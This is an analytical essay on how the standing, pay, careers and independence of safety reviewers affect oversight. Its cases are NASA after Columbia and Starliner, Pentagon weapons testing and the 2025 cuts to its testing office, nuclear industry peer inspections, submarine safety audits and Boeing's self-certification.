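The 1986 reform gave the head of safety high rank but no direct authority or control of the money. NASA later gave the job to two former shuttle commanders. Frederick Gregory ran the headquarters safety office from 1992 to 2001 and later became the agency's deputy administrator. Bryan O'Connor took over in 2002 and was in charge of the office at the time of the Columbia accident. The top safety job could therefore attract distinguished people, and even lead to promotion, while safety careers lower down were losing prestige. An astronaut's reputation may help in an argument with another senior official, but it doesn't pay for engineers at a center or give them the authority to stop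 a launch.

The Columbia board judged that the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers who studied the foam strike during the flight, was well led and had the right expertise. But its charter was vague, and it had little direct connection to the managers running the mission. Those managers had decided early that the strike was a maintenance issue and saw no need for the images of the shuttle that the engineers wanted. Team members told the board that they feared ridicule from peers and managers if they raised contrary views. The board found that the safety representatives at the meetings were "present but passive." Technical skill was evidently not enough for people who had no power over the decision, whether or not they worked in safety.

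Low standing can still make it harder to get money and authority. In the 1990s people could propose large cuts to safety staff partly because the staff had few influential defenders. A department with a poor reputation also attracts fewer good engineers and loses more technical arguments, and so appears to deserve its reputation. These effects are plausible, but we can't measure them from NASA's history.

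The example of the shuttle safety panel also suggests that raising a safety group's standing can backfire. Having program staff on the panel presumably gave it more technical weight, and their colleagues may have taken it more seriously, but it was no longer independent. Before admired builders start work as reviewers, an organization would do well to settle who will pay them and what they will have the power to stop.

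### What NASA changed after Columbia

NASA now has the separate technical authority that the Columbia board recommended. A program manager who wants an exception to a safety requirement needs a decision from someone with that authority.

NASA recently advertised one of these posts, the chief safety officer of its Space Reactors Division. The officer represents the headquarters safety office at the division's reviews, rules on waiver requests and leads independent work on serious risks. The person chosen receives a temporary promotion for three to five years, then returns to a position at or above their old grade. These terms reward people for taking the job and protect their earlier rank, but don't guarantee that they keep the higher grade.

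NASA can also make the promotion permanent without another competition, or end it at any time. The power to end it could undermine the officer's independence if managers in the reactor division had a say in the decision. Applicants must already have led safety and mission assurance work (NASA's term for safety, reliability and quality combined) at a senior level. The post therefore suits an experienced safety specialist better than a reactor designer who wants to try reviewing for a few years.

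In 2003 NASA also founded the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in direct response to the complaint that reviewers could not check the builders' figures. The center carries out its own tests and analyses of technical problems in NASA's programs. Soon afterward, Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld pointed out that it had no procedures for reviewing system safety across those programs and, to their surprise, did not include system safety engineering at all. They work in that field and could be expected to notice, but the omission fits the earlier pattern, in which NASA respected engineers who worked on safety problems more than it respected safety engineers.

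The NASA Engineering and Safety Center takes some of its people from elsewhere in NASA on long-term rotation. An engineer who accepts could miss promotions at home, because NASA's field centers reserve some vacancies for their own employees. NASA has dealt with this in the eligibility rules for those jobs. NASA's *Explosives Safety Specialist Job in Houston, TX* (2026) advertised a senior safety post at Johnson Space Center in May 2026. The post was open only to current Johnson staff and to NASA employees on long-term rotation to the Engineering and Safety Center or to another agency-wide safety organization, the NASA Safety Center. NASA's *Explosives Safety Specialist Job in Kennedy Space Center, FL* had an equivalent provision for Kennedy. NASA had already used the same wording for a safety job at Johnson in April 2024.

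An undated NASA notice extends the rule to senior aerospace engineers at Johnson, whose work can include designing, developing and testing flight systems. This matters more for rotation than the explosives jobs do, because it gives someone at a safety center a way to return to building flight systems.

The rule lets people on rotation apply for the job but doesn't give them a right of return, and they have to compete with candidates whom the hiring managers may see every day. As worded, it doesn't require applicants to have come from the center with the vacancy, so a tour could also open up jobs elsewhere in NASA. The notices don't record how many people on rotation apply or succeed.

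NASA also kept appointing former astronauts to lead safety at headquarters. O'Connor stayed until 2011, and Terrence Wilcutt, who had also commanded shuttle flights, succeeded him. NASA had followed this practice before the accident, so it can't explain any improvement afterward.

### A rotation scheme that few people wanted

NASA's *Rotational Program for Scientists* describes the agency's effort to offer voluntary rotation more widely. A 2021 study of the science workforce had recommended a structured program, and NASA tried one in the fall of 2022. Managers at headquarters and several centers were to offer assignments of six months to a year, and civil service scientists could apply. Some assignments were part-time, and some allowed remote work.

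Managers offered few assignments, and not enough scientists applied. NASA decided it couldn't sustain the program, and also found that moving people between centers added difficulties. It still encourages temporary assignments arranged locally.

NASA did not publish the number of posts or applicants, and these were scientists, not engineers moving into safety. Still, the result shows that flexible terms and official encouragement may not be enough. A manager who lends someone out has to cover that person's work, while any benefits come later or go to another team. The Engineering and Safety Center has an advantage because it needs people for its own work. A safety organization that relies on other managers to create assignments for its recruits is likely to get too few.

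### Did the changes last?

NASA still had technical authorities and safety rotations in 2026, more than two decades after the Columbia accident. Early in 2025, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (2025) credited the agency with "meaningful progress" on the panel's recommendations from the past several years. But a year later, according to a NASA summary, the panel listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges, along with its workforce, budgets and purchasing.

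In between, NASA had lost about 4,000 civil servants, nearly 22 percent. *NASA* (2026), an annual assessment by the renamed Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that 25 of NASA's 36 major projects had reported effects from the reduced staffing. *Cuts and Closures Compromised Goddard's Mission* (Cartier, 2026) reported that lost staff and the rapid consolidation of facilities had compromised the ability of Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland to handle future missions safely.

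The 2025 reductions were part of a government-wide effort to shrink the federal workforce, whereas the Kraft report had singled out safety staff. GAO's figures don't separate safety staff from other employees, so they don't show whether safety lost standing relative to building. But a general shortage can weaken review even if reviewers are as respected as before. It also gives managers a good reason not to release their best engineers for a tour at a safety center.

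According to SpaceQ, the panel was also concerned that contracts under which NASA buys a service from a company blur responsibility for safety, and it warned that NASA was losing the technical oversight it needed. NASA had a similar problem after 1996, when it handed shuttle work to a contractor and lost many of the people who could have judged how well that work was done.

When Boeing's Starliner capsule had propulsion problems in 2024, NASA managers took the doubts about the hardware seriously, as Columbia's managers had not. Astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams had flown the capsule to the International Space Station on a mission planned to last 8 to 14 days. After studying the flight data and running tests on the ground, NASA brought the capsule back empty that September, a decision that embarrassed both the agency and Boeing. The astronauts came home on a SpaceX flight in March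 2025.

The investigation was less reassuring about what came before. In February 2025 NASA chartered an independent team to examine technical, organizational and cultural causes. It published the findings a year later and classed the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Administrator Jared Isaacman also released his letter to staff about the report, a step NASASpaceflight (2026) described as part of a drive for transparency. In the announcement, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *NASA Releases Starliner CFT Investigation Report* (2026), Isaacman looked beyond technical problems to NASA's "overarching programmatic objectives of having two providers."

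Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, saw in Starliner many of the same difficulties with dissent and bad news that he and two colleagues had found when they studied Columbia. A researcher who knows one accident well may be quick to see it in another, and nobody died on Starliner. But if a program's goals could still distort decisions in 2024, a separate technical authority had not been enough to prevent it. The safety panel also asked NASA to declare mishaps promptly. NASA announced the Starliner mishap's classification about 17 months after the capsule returned to Earth.

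NASA has started to rebuild its technical staff. Isaacman announced in February 2026 that hiring would resume, and he plans to convert some contractor jobs into civil service posts, which would partly reverse the outsourcing of the 1990s. NOTUS's *Staffing Cuts Are Threatening NASA’s Plan to Land on the Moon* describes a new scheme, NASA Force, which recruits technical staff for two years and can make their jobs permanent. Two years gives recruits little time to learn a spacecraft well enough to challenge its builders, so the scheme's value for safety will depend largely on how many stay. Money may again decide whether the rebuilding succeeds, since the President's 2027 budget request would cut NASA's funding by more than 20 percent.

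In October 2026 the safety panel praised many of Isaacman's changes but was preparing to recommend that NASA re-examine Artemis IV, its next planned Moon landing. *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (Smith, 2026) reports that NASA requires only one uncrewed landing test and no demonstration that the lander can return to lunar orbit. Isaacman wants the landing to happen before President Trump leaves office in January 2029.

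The panel can advise NASA to change its plans but can't make it do so. In February it recommended a similar rethink of Artemis III, and NASA changed that mission from a lunar landing to a test in Earth orbit. Isaacman said the agency was already planning to change, so it is unclear how much the panel's advice mattered. The panel is challenging the plan for Artemis IV, which the Administrator is determined to carry out.

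## How do US defense test organizations mix short military tours with permanent civilian staff?

In the US military services' test organizations, officers who have recently served in operating units work for a few years alongside civilians who may stay for decades. The services run their own trials, and the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, staffed mostly by civilians, oversees them. Congress created the post of Director in 1983 as an outside check on new weapons.

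### Who runs which tests

Engineers use developmental tests to find out whether a design works and meets its specifications. The tests range from trials of single components to simulations and tests of whole systems. The service buying the weapon is responsible for these tests, though the contractor often does much of the work.

Operational tests come later. GAO explains that the law defines them as field tests under realistic conditions to find out whether a weapon is effective and suitable for combat use by "typical military users." A weapon is effective if troops can accomplish the mission with it, and suitable if they can keep it in service, which depends on factors such as reliability, maintenance and safety. A missile launcher that hits every target may still be unsuitable if it breaks down every few days. Each service has an operational test agency, separate from the weapon's developers,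 that plans and runs these tests.

The separation of testers from developers dates from the early 1970s. The National Research Council's *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* (1998), a chapter of a study of defense testing, traces it to complaints that test agencies in the late 1960s often had high staff turnover and worked for the organizations developing the weapons. In 1971 Congress required the Pentagon to report operational test results. The Deputy Secretary of Defense told each service to give the tests to a command that was independent of the developers and reported directly to the service's chief.

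That still left each service judging weapons it wanted to buy. Program offices, which manage a weapon's development and purchase, had reason to keep from Congress any bad results that could delay or end the program. According to the Council, this was a primary reason Congress created the Director, who advises the Secretary of Defense but reports to Congress as well. A major weapon can't go beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing. The Director must approve the testing before it starts, and afterward report whether it was adequate and whether it showed the weapon to be effective and suitable.

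A bad test report rarely leads to a weapon's cancellation. The Council knew of only four major systems in 12 years for which many observers considered failure in operational testing a main reason for cancellation. The services usually fix a weapon that fails and test it again.

At first the Director's office relied heavily on the services it was supposed to check. GAO found in 1987 that the office observed too few tests and had copied many of its reports word for word from service documents. Officials agreed and mainly blamed a staff shortage. By 1998 the office depended less on the services' reports.

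### Officers, civilians and contractors

The Navy's test agency, the Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR), organizes its staff mainly by type of warfare, such as undersea or aviation. OPTEVFOR's *Operational Test and Evaluation Manual* (2021) says that the operational experience and judgment of the naval personnel running a test are "of utmost importance" to the validity of its results. Sailors from the fleet operate and maintain the weapon during the test. An officer recently back from sea can tell whether the test resembles a real mission and whether a tired crew could follow the maintenance instructions.

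Civilians provide more continuity. Michelle Leccia has been OPTEVFOR's chief of staff since March 2022. She began her career at Norfolk Naval Shipyard, where she supported nuclear-powered ships, so she brought experience in a building role to an assessing organization.

US military officers generally change posts every two to four years, but the description that OPTEVFOR, the Navy's operational test organization, gives of itself doesn't include tour lengths or staff numbers. *Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center* reports that AFOTEC, the Air Force's equivalent, has more than 670 staff at its headquarters and four detachments, but that total combines military and civilian personnel.

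The Army's figures are more detailed, but they cover developmental testing. They come from *Developmental Test & Evaluation* (2008), a report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense.

| Army developmental test staff | 1991 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1,836 (17%) | 61 (1%) |
| Government civilians | 5,610 (53%) | 3,076 (40%) |
| Contractors (full-time equivalent) | 3,072 (29%) | 4,599 (59%) |

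Many of the soldiers whose posts disappeared had recent field experience and training as testers. Early in a weapon's development, they had advised developers on how troops might use it. Without them, the Army had to borrow soldiers from operating units that were already busy. It later formed a brigade at Fort Bliss, Texas, to support tests of one large program, the Future Combat Systems.

The task force considered civilians the stable part of the workforce. The Army hired and released contractors as the workload changed, so it couldn't count on them to remember how earlier tests had gone wrong. An organization that replaces civilians with contractors may therefore lose continuity even if its headcount stays about the same.

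### Why officers rarely become statisticians

Operational testers usually have few weapons to test and little time, so the design of the test matters a lot. The National Research Council gives the example of a plan to buy 1,000 missiles, which should come within lethal range of their targets at least 80 percent of the time. Testers want to estimate the success rate to within 5 percentage points, with 90 percent confidence.

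The standard formula for the number of firings is z²p(1 − p)/d², where p is the expected success rate (0.8), d is the margin of error (0.05) and z is 1.645 for 90 percent confidence. This gives about 174 missiles. Correcting for the limited stock of 1,000 lowers the number to about 148, but the test would still use up 15 percent of the stock.

A good statistician can often reduce the number of test firings needed, by choosing test conditions more efficiently or combining the results with data from earlier tests. But the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) reported that many people in defense testing believed statisticians would only ask for tests that nobody could afford. Its panel knew of only one full-time employee with a doctorate in statistics at the three largest service test agencies. It concluded that statistical expertise there and in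 the Director's office was "currently inadequate" for their missions.

The panel thought military rotation was part of the reason. Officers need to prepare for a series of different assignments, and advanced statistical training would take time from other subjects they need for promotion. Rickover had responded to a similar problem by keeping his engineers in place. The panel accepted that officers would keep rotating and recommended more statistical training for civilian staff.

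Statisticians hired from outside would also have needed to learn about the weapons, how troops use them and how the Pentagon buys them, which the panel warned could take quite a while. An officer on a short tour could supply some of that knowledge but would probably leave before learning the statistics, so statisticians and officers need each other.

Senior officials' mistakes with statistics could also spoil a test before it began. In one case, officials approved a requirement that a jamming device improve aircraft survival by a set percentage. Meeting it would have required more than 100 percent of the aircraft to survive. The panel wanted test staff to help write requirements, partly to catch errors like this.

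A U.S. Navy budget document describes extra funding from 2011, partly to improve civilian expertise in statistics and modeling. OPTEVFOR's 2021 manual makes statistical design of experiments a standard part of planning. Neither document shows how many trained statisticians the Navy gained.

### Did staff cuts make weapons fail?

The Defense Science Board set up its task force in 2007 because so many weapons were failing operational tests. Since 2000, testers had found about half of the programs that completed initial operational testing ineffective, unsuitable or both. Poor reliability was the most common problem. *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results* (DiPetto, 2008) reports suitability failure rates as high as 80 percent for some kinds of system.

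These failures followed large cuts to developmental test staff. The Army's developmental test command shrank by 45 percent during the 1990s. The Navy cut its developmental test workforce by 10 percent, and the Air Force cut its own by about 15 percent from 1992. One center that bought weapons went from 50 reliability engineers in 1997 to five in 2007.

The link between cuts and failures is most convincing for the reliability engineers, who wrote reliability requirements into contracts and checked progress during development. At another center, the initial contract for a major system contained no suitability requirements. The system's software crashed so often in operational testing that the testers stopped the test.

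But the task force did not show that staff cuts caused the overall rise in failures. Over the same years, the Pentagon dropped many military standards, gave contractors more control and bought more complex systems. Most programs also stopped "reliability growth" testing, in which engineers repeatedly test a system during development and fix what breaks. The task force blamed the combination of changes and did not compare programs that had lost many testers with similar programs that had lost few.

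The Navy's results are a reason for caution, because keeping most of its testers evidently didn't prevent reliability problems. The Navy made the smallest cuts and its staff still did hands-on developmental testing, yet its programs averaged only 67 percent suitable in 264 operational test events from 1999 to 2007. That figure isn't directly comparable with the one for the whole Pentagon, which counts programs instead of test events.

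More testers might not have helped some programs. The task force found that the officials who certified weapons as ready for operational testing usually knew about serious shortcomings but rarely delayed the test. It also wrote that no amount of testing could make up for a program's neglect of reliability from the start. The operational testers found the problems, but only after they had become expensive to fix.

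Congress responded in 2009 with a law requiring a new developmental testing office, which GAO reported was in place by 2010. GAO then warned in *Weapons Acquisition Reform* that planned cuts of nearly $1.2 billion to test ranges over five years could offset some of the gains in staff. The Defense Science Board (2024) again raised the need for a trained test workforce, among other issues.

### What a test job does for a career

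The 2008 task force found that developmental testing's low place in the organization made it harder to recruit senior people with field test experience. The Pentagon had broken up its central developmental test office in 1999 and moved what remained down the hierarchy, then down again in 2002. The surviving offices lacked the "clout" to guide programs.

Testing has much higher standing in military aviation. The Navy and Air Force each run a test pilot school, where experienced pilots spend about a year learning to fly unfamiliar aircraft and measure how they behave. NASA considered only graduates of test pilot schools when it chose its first astronauts in 1959. Frederick Gregory and Bryan O'Connor, the shuttle commanders who later ran NASA's safety office, trained at the Navy's school. So did Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, who flew Starliner.

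A graduate can also reach the top of operational testing. NDIA's *Rear Admiral Paul Sohl (USN)* describes a fighter pilot with engineering degrees from MIT and Stanford who attended the Navy's school and later commanded OPTEVFOR. But to know whether test jobs help officers in general, we would need to compare promotion rates for officers who had held one with those for similar officers who had not.

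The schools' prestige probably comes from competitive entry, difficult flying and a skill that other pilots respect. Many graduates use that skill in developmental tests, where they work closely with the people who build the aircraft. Because their standing depends largely on flying skill, it may not carry over to an officer who has to tell a program office that its new truck is unreliable.

An officer who expects to return to a ship or squadron after a test tour has a reason to be strict, since they may have to use the weapon in combat. An officer who hopes to join a program office has the opposite incentive. The National Research Council notes that program managers earn promotion by getting their programs to the next stage, so they have little reason to welcome a tester known for causing delays.

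After a test, a group of about six to eight people, including testers and representatives of the program manager, decides which apparent failures count, and small judgments can change the results a lot. Suppose a radar breaks down ten times in 1,000 hours, an average of 100 hours between failures. If the group excludes four breakdowns as operator mistakes, the average rises to 167 hours. Those exclusions may be correct, but a tester who wants to please the program office could agree to them too easily.

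The services now want testers to work with programs from the start. In 2019 the heads of their test agencies agreed on principles that describe operational testing as "independent, but also a partner." In December 2025 GAO recommended involving testers in planning how to develop and buy weapons. Early involvement lets testers point out problems while they are still cheap to fix. But testers may later judge a design they helped to shape, which makes a separate check by the Director's office more valuable.

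### The 2025 cuts to the Director's office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited the office to 30 civilian positions, including no more than one senior executive, and 15 military staff. It also ended contractor support within seven days, though the office could ask for some back after 60 days. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and nonessential work that the law didn't require and that slowed weapons delivery. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

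Counts of the earlier staff differ. Military Times (2025) reported 94 people, of whom 82 were civilians. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, while Senator Warren's office (2026) cites a figure of 126 from slides in the same GAO report. The order cut civilian numbers by between 63 and 76 percent, depending on the count used.

The order also changed the balance between short tours and permanent staff. Based on Military Times figures, the military share of the office would rise from 13 percent to a third. The office lost much of the civilian expertise that the National Research Council had wanted to strengthen. Hegseth chose Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, as acting Director, which put a testing specialist from one service in charge of overseeing tests for all of them.

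According to GAO, the remaining staff took on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. For about two months, they also lost access to a central collection of test data because a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed it. The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, although GAO found that several factors contributed to the decision to reduce it.

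The cuts also affected the office's standing. GAO found that the office's senior civilian executives had dealt with the military leaders of weapons programs on "more equal standing" and had kept the office running smoothly when administrations and Directors changed. Lower-ranking staff may find it harder to get a general to listen, even if they know just as much about a weapon.

GAO acknowledged that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented problems. This warning is a judgment about risk, based largely on staffing data and interviews with officials. GAO did not identify a weapon that had already reached troops with a serious flaw because of the cuts. Fewer people are now looking for such flaws, which might take years to appear.

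The Pentagon has restored some positions. By January 2026 the office had 45 authorized civilian positions, half the number in GAO's table for May 2025. The team for space and strategic weapons, which had been cut from 14 positions to three, was back up to nine, while the team for land warfare, cut from 19 to four, had only five. Congress also passed a law requiring the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's duties.

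In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts. They wrote that the Pentagon had still not given Congress a required analysis of the effects, and asked whether the services or defense companies had helped choose which programs to drop from oversight. They also objected that the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. At the end of the month, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon was still defending the cuts as a way to save money.

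## What happens when reviewers are borrowed from the organizations under review?

A review body can get engineers with up-to-date experience by borrowing them from the organizations it reviews. These engineers keep their jobs with their employers and usually return to them, so their careers depend on the industry they are judging. US nuclear power companies have lent staff to inspect one another's plants for decades. At Boeing, employees certify the company's aircraft on the government's behalf, and some have described pressure from their managers.

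### How nuclear plants lend inspectors

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The companies fund INPO according to how many reactors they own, and their executives, mostly CEOs, sit on its board.

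The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill later studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the commission's report, describes inspection teams of about 20 people. A third are INPO's permanent inspectors, and a third are on loan from power companies for 18 to 24 months. The rest are peer evaluators, who join for a single inspection and can't work for the company being inspected.

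INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) lists a permanent staff of about 300, or 360 including people on long-term loan. Companies also supplied more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006. Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, reports a similar balance of 300 staff and about 60 people on loan.

When the oil spill report was written, INPO inspected each site every two years. A team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where it watched operators do simulator exercises. Writing and reviewing the findings took another week or two. Inspectors averaged four or five inspections a year, so an engineer on a long loan would take part in roughly six to ten and could compare more plants than most people who stay at one.

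The permanent inspectors provide continuity, and INPO matches industry salaries so that it can hire people as skilled as those they inspect. The Deepwater Horizon commission contrasted this with government agencies, which often can't pay enough to attract such experts.

As a further safeguard, INPO has five people decide whether to accredit a plant's training program, and three of them must come from outside the nuclear utilities. NASA's shuttle safety panel had no effective rule of this kind, and the program it reviewed gradually took it over.

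### What a loan does for a career

INPO's *New Nuclear* advertises its loan program as a way to develop nuclear leaders. INPO also expects member companies to participate fully, which should make it harder for a manager to refuse to release anyone. NASA's rotation scheme for scientists was voluntary, and it failed partly because managers offered few assignments. However, a company that has to lend someone can still choose not to lend its best people.

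INPO also lends a few of its permanent staff to member companies, mainly for the staff's professional development. Jeff Place, an INPO executive vice president, had worked at four nuclear stations before joining INPO as a senior evaluator. Place later took a senior building role on loan, as vice president of nuclear fleet operations at the power company Xcel Energy, and then returned to INPO.

Ho Nieh, a vice president at Southern Nuclear, had been on loan to INPO for more than a year when President Trump nominated Nieh to the NRC in August 2025, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. The loan evidently didn't hurt Nieh's career, but Nieh had also spent nearly 20 years at the NRC, which may have mattered more to the nomination. We can infer little from two executives' careers about whether a maintenance supervisor is more likely to get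 promoted after two years at INPO's headquarters in Atlanta.

### Why companies accept harsh reviews

A serious accident at one nuclear plant can turn the public against all of them. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, explains that companies united against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities," in a passage the Deepwater Horizon commission quotes. Officials told Rees that each company had behaved like an "island unto itself" before Three Mile Island.

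This shared risk gives a borrowed inspector a reason to be strict, because an accident at the inspected plant would also hurt the inspector's employer. But the inspector also has a reason to be lenient, because the inspected plant may later send people to review the inspector's plant, and each company might prefer a gentle review. Permanent inspectors are a useful check on such leniency because they have no plant to protect.

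INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual conference, its president gathers the CEOs in a private room and tells them every site's grade. Any CEO whose plant received a 4 must explain it immediately. Later, at a dinner for all attendees, INPO congratulates the plants that received a 1. A former chief nuclear officer compared that grade to winning an Academy Award.

Grades also affect what companies pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage and interruptions at the plants, reads INPO's assessments and charges top-rated sites less. It requires plant owners to belong to INPO or prove that they have equivalent oversight. The insurer is a mutual company, owned by its customers, so other plant owners share the cost of a large claim. INPO can suspend a company that ignores its findings, which would make insurance harder to obtain, but by 2007 it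 had never needed to.

INPO's best-known confrontation was over Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The response from the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not satisfy INPO. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down, and an industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan to restart it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Peers were willing to help end the careers of executives at another company, although closing the plant took an order from the NRC.

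Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the inspectors usually are, because INPO keeps plant grades confidential, though it does notify the NRC of serious problems at particular plants. Around 2011, roughly 80 to 90 percent of sites received one of the top two grades. That could mean most plants were well run or the inspectors were generous.

The industry's performance did improve. According to INPO, a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, and most had none by 2007. But companies and the NRC also changed how they worked over those years, and Place gives the companies most of the credit. INPO's regular inspections also failed to prevent the corrosion of a reactor vessel's lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which was discovered in 2002. INPO blamed weaknesses in the plant's safety culture, which it now examines in every inspection. The Union of Concerned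 Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an organization funded by the industry can be impartial.

### Submarine safety audits

The US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, is meant to keep submarines from flooding and to make sure they can surface if they do. One office at the Naval Sea Systems Command audits the organizations that design, build and repair submarines. It also audits each new submarine, and any submarine that has had more than six months of repairs or upgrades.

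In an early report from its exchange with the Navy, NASA (2002) noted that the audits draw on experts from Navy laboratories, shipyards and other field organizations. The Navy also audits shipyards, so some of these experts work for organizations that are themselves audited. A permanent office runs the audits, much as INPO's permanent staff run its reviews.

Borrowed experts have less room for leniency in SUBSAFE audits than at INPO, which discourages inspectors from working through a checklist. SUBSAFE auditors compare the work with fixed written requirements. After a long overhaul, they choose at least three critical components and check who installed each one, whether that person had the right training, who witnessed the tests and where the material came from. A friendly auditor can't easily overlook a missing test record, because the next auditor may ask for it.

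Many of the people responsible also face the danger themselves, because senior managers, designers and shipyard workers routinely go to sea on a submarine's first trials after construction or major repairs. This gives them a good reason to care whether another shipyard's valves work, even if they care little about its reputation.

One weakness of the program is that the shipyard's own quality department audits shorter repairs, though the fleet command does a second audit. Another is that the central audit office belongs to the same organization as the managers of submarines already in service. NASA reported that the office kept its independence from those managers, but a senior representative of the office co-chaired the study.

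NASA and the Navy later agreed to lend people to each other. In September 2002, NASA staff had watched the Navy audit the Electric Boat shipyard in Groton, Connecticut. That December, NASA (2003) announced an agreement that allowed each organization to take part in the other's engineering investigations. SpaceNews reported a later agreement that let each join the other's audits. By then, Navy staff had taken part in a safety audit at a NASA center as part of the shuttle's return to flight.

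A Navy auditor at NASA has no job to protect there and no old friends in the program, but probably knows much less about spacecraft than NASA's engineers do. Bryan O'Connor, then NASA's head of safety, said the aim was for NASA and the Navy to learn from each other's ways of checking compliance, so the exchange was partly training. Neither announcement mentions any problem found by a visiting auditor.

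### Boeing employees who certify Boeing aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that aircraft meet US safety rules, but it delegates much of the checking to manufacturers' own employees. At Boeing, more than 1,000 of these employees, called "unit members," inspect parts, approve designs, witness tests or do related administrative work for the FAA while remaining on Boeing's payroll.

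Congress ordered a review in 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. An expert panel held more than 250 interviews, read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, and published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*.

Boeing had already tried to make unit members more independent. In 2021 it separated the management of their certification work from the design engineers and business units. A year later it appointed an ombudsperson to advise members with concerns. The panel concluded that the reorganization had reduced opportunities for retaliation but that some remained, especially in decisions about salaries and furloughs.

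Some engineers told the panel that they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. The company supervisor, who had authority over an engineer's pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of that engineer's certification work. A supervisor who resented a rejected design could therefore influence both the engineer's next raise and the official record of how well the engineer did the FAA's work.

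Some unit members said managers treated them differently or made unrequested changes to their assignments. The panel also cited limited career growth as one way members might suffer for raising safety concerns or making decisions Boeing disliked. Some employees said they did not get expected raises after speaking up, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Boeing responded that it strictly prohibits retaliation.

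The panel did not work out how often this happened, and people with grievances may have been especially willing to talk. But Boeing could not show that the problem was rare or shrinking. When the panel asked for measurements of how well the reforms were working, the company provided none.

Some of the protections made it harder to share expertise. Engineers who had to prove that a design met the rules hesitated to discuss it with unit members, because others might see a heated argument as interference. Experienced members were also leaving, and interviewees worried that Boeing was not replacing them, although it had introduced incentive pay. Those who remained had less time to train newcomers.

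FAA managers could also overrule a unit member who stood firm. Agency staff described cases in which Boeing and FAA managers reached agreements that overrode the unit member and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. Independence from Boeing's managers would not have helped the unit member in those cases.

The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in September 2024, in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The panel had given Boeing six months to produce a plan. According to remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee, which describe continuing interference as unacceptable, the FAA's Administrator cut this to 90 days. But under the recommendation on annual audits, Boeing and the FAA have only to consider whether removing supervisors would protect engineers better, so they could carry it out in full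 and leave the supervisors in place.

### What separates the cases

INPO's peer evaluators and Boeing's unit members are both paid by the industry they review. But the peer evaluators judge another company's plant, where no manager decides their next promotion, while Boeing's unit members judge their own employer's aircraft. Boeing's reforms could not change this. They changed the official reporting lines, but where the old supervisors stayed in charge, unit members still reported to them in practice.

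Nuclear plant owners and aircraft makers also have different incentives. A nuclear accident threatens every plant owner, so competitors have a reason to pay for strict inspections and lend people for them. If a Boeing aircraft crashes, a rival manufacturer may gain orders. Aircraft makers would also be reluctant to let a competitor's engineers study an unfinished design.

The Deepwater Horizon commission faced a similar difficulty when it proposed a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Oil companies use more varied technology than nuclear companies and might not want to show it to inspectors from competitors, although the commission argued that the spill had hurt every oil company, as Three Mile Island had hurt every nuclear company. The nuclear industry may be developing the same problem. INPO is preparing nondisclosure agreements with some developers of new reactors, who want to protect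 their designs, and has had little contact with others.

The cases differ in several ways at once, so they can't show how much each difference matters. But a financial example in the commission's report suggests that shared losses are not enough. Large US investment banks had every reason to fear one another's failure. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let them each assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The banks badly underestimated the danger of falling house prices, and four years later the SEC's chairman ended the program and called it "fundamentally flawed."

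## What gives safety work its standing, and can rotation raise it?

Matching builders' pay, as INPO does, is only one way to make a reviewing job attractive. Capable engineers also care what colleagues think of the work and how it will affect their careers. Rotation might help with both by filling safety jobs with people whom builders already respect.

### How low standing sustains itself

If engineers expect a safety job to hurt their careers, the best of them look for other work. The safety office then fills its posts with less capable people, who miss serious problems or raise trivial ones. Builders stop paying attention to the reviews, which gives good engineers another reason not to apply.

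The cycle can also raise the standing of safety work. A respected engineer takes a safety job, finds a flaw the designers missed and persuades them to fix it. The designers take the next review more seriously, and other good engineers begin to see the job as worthwhile.

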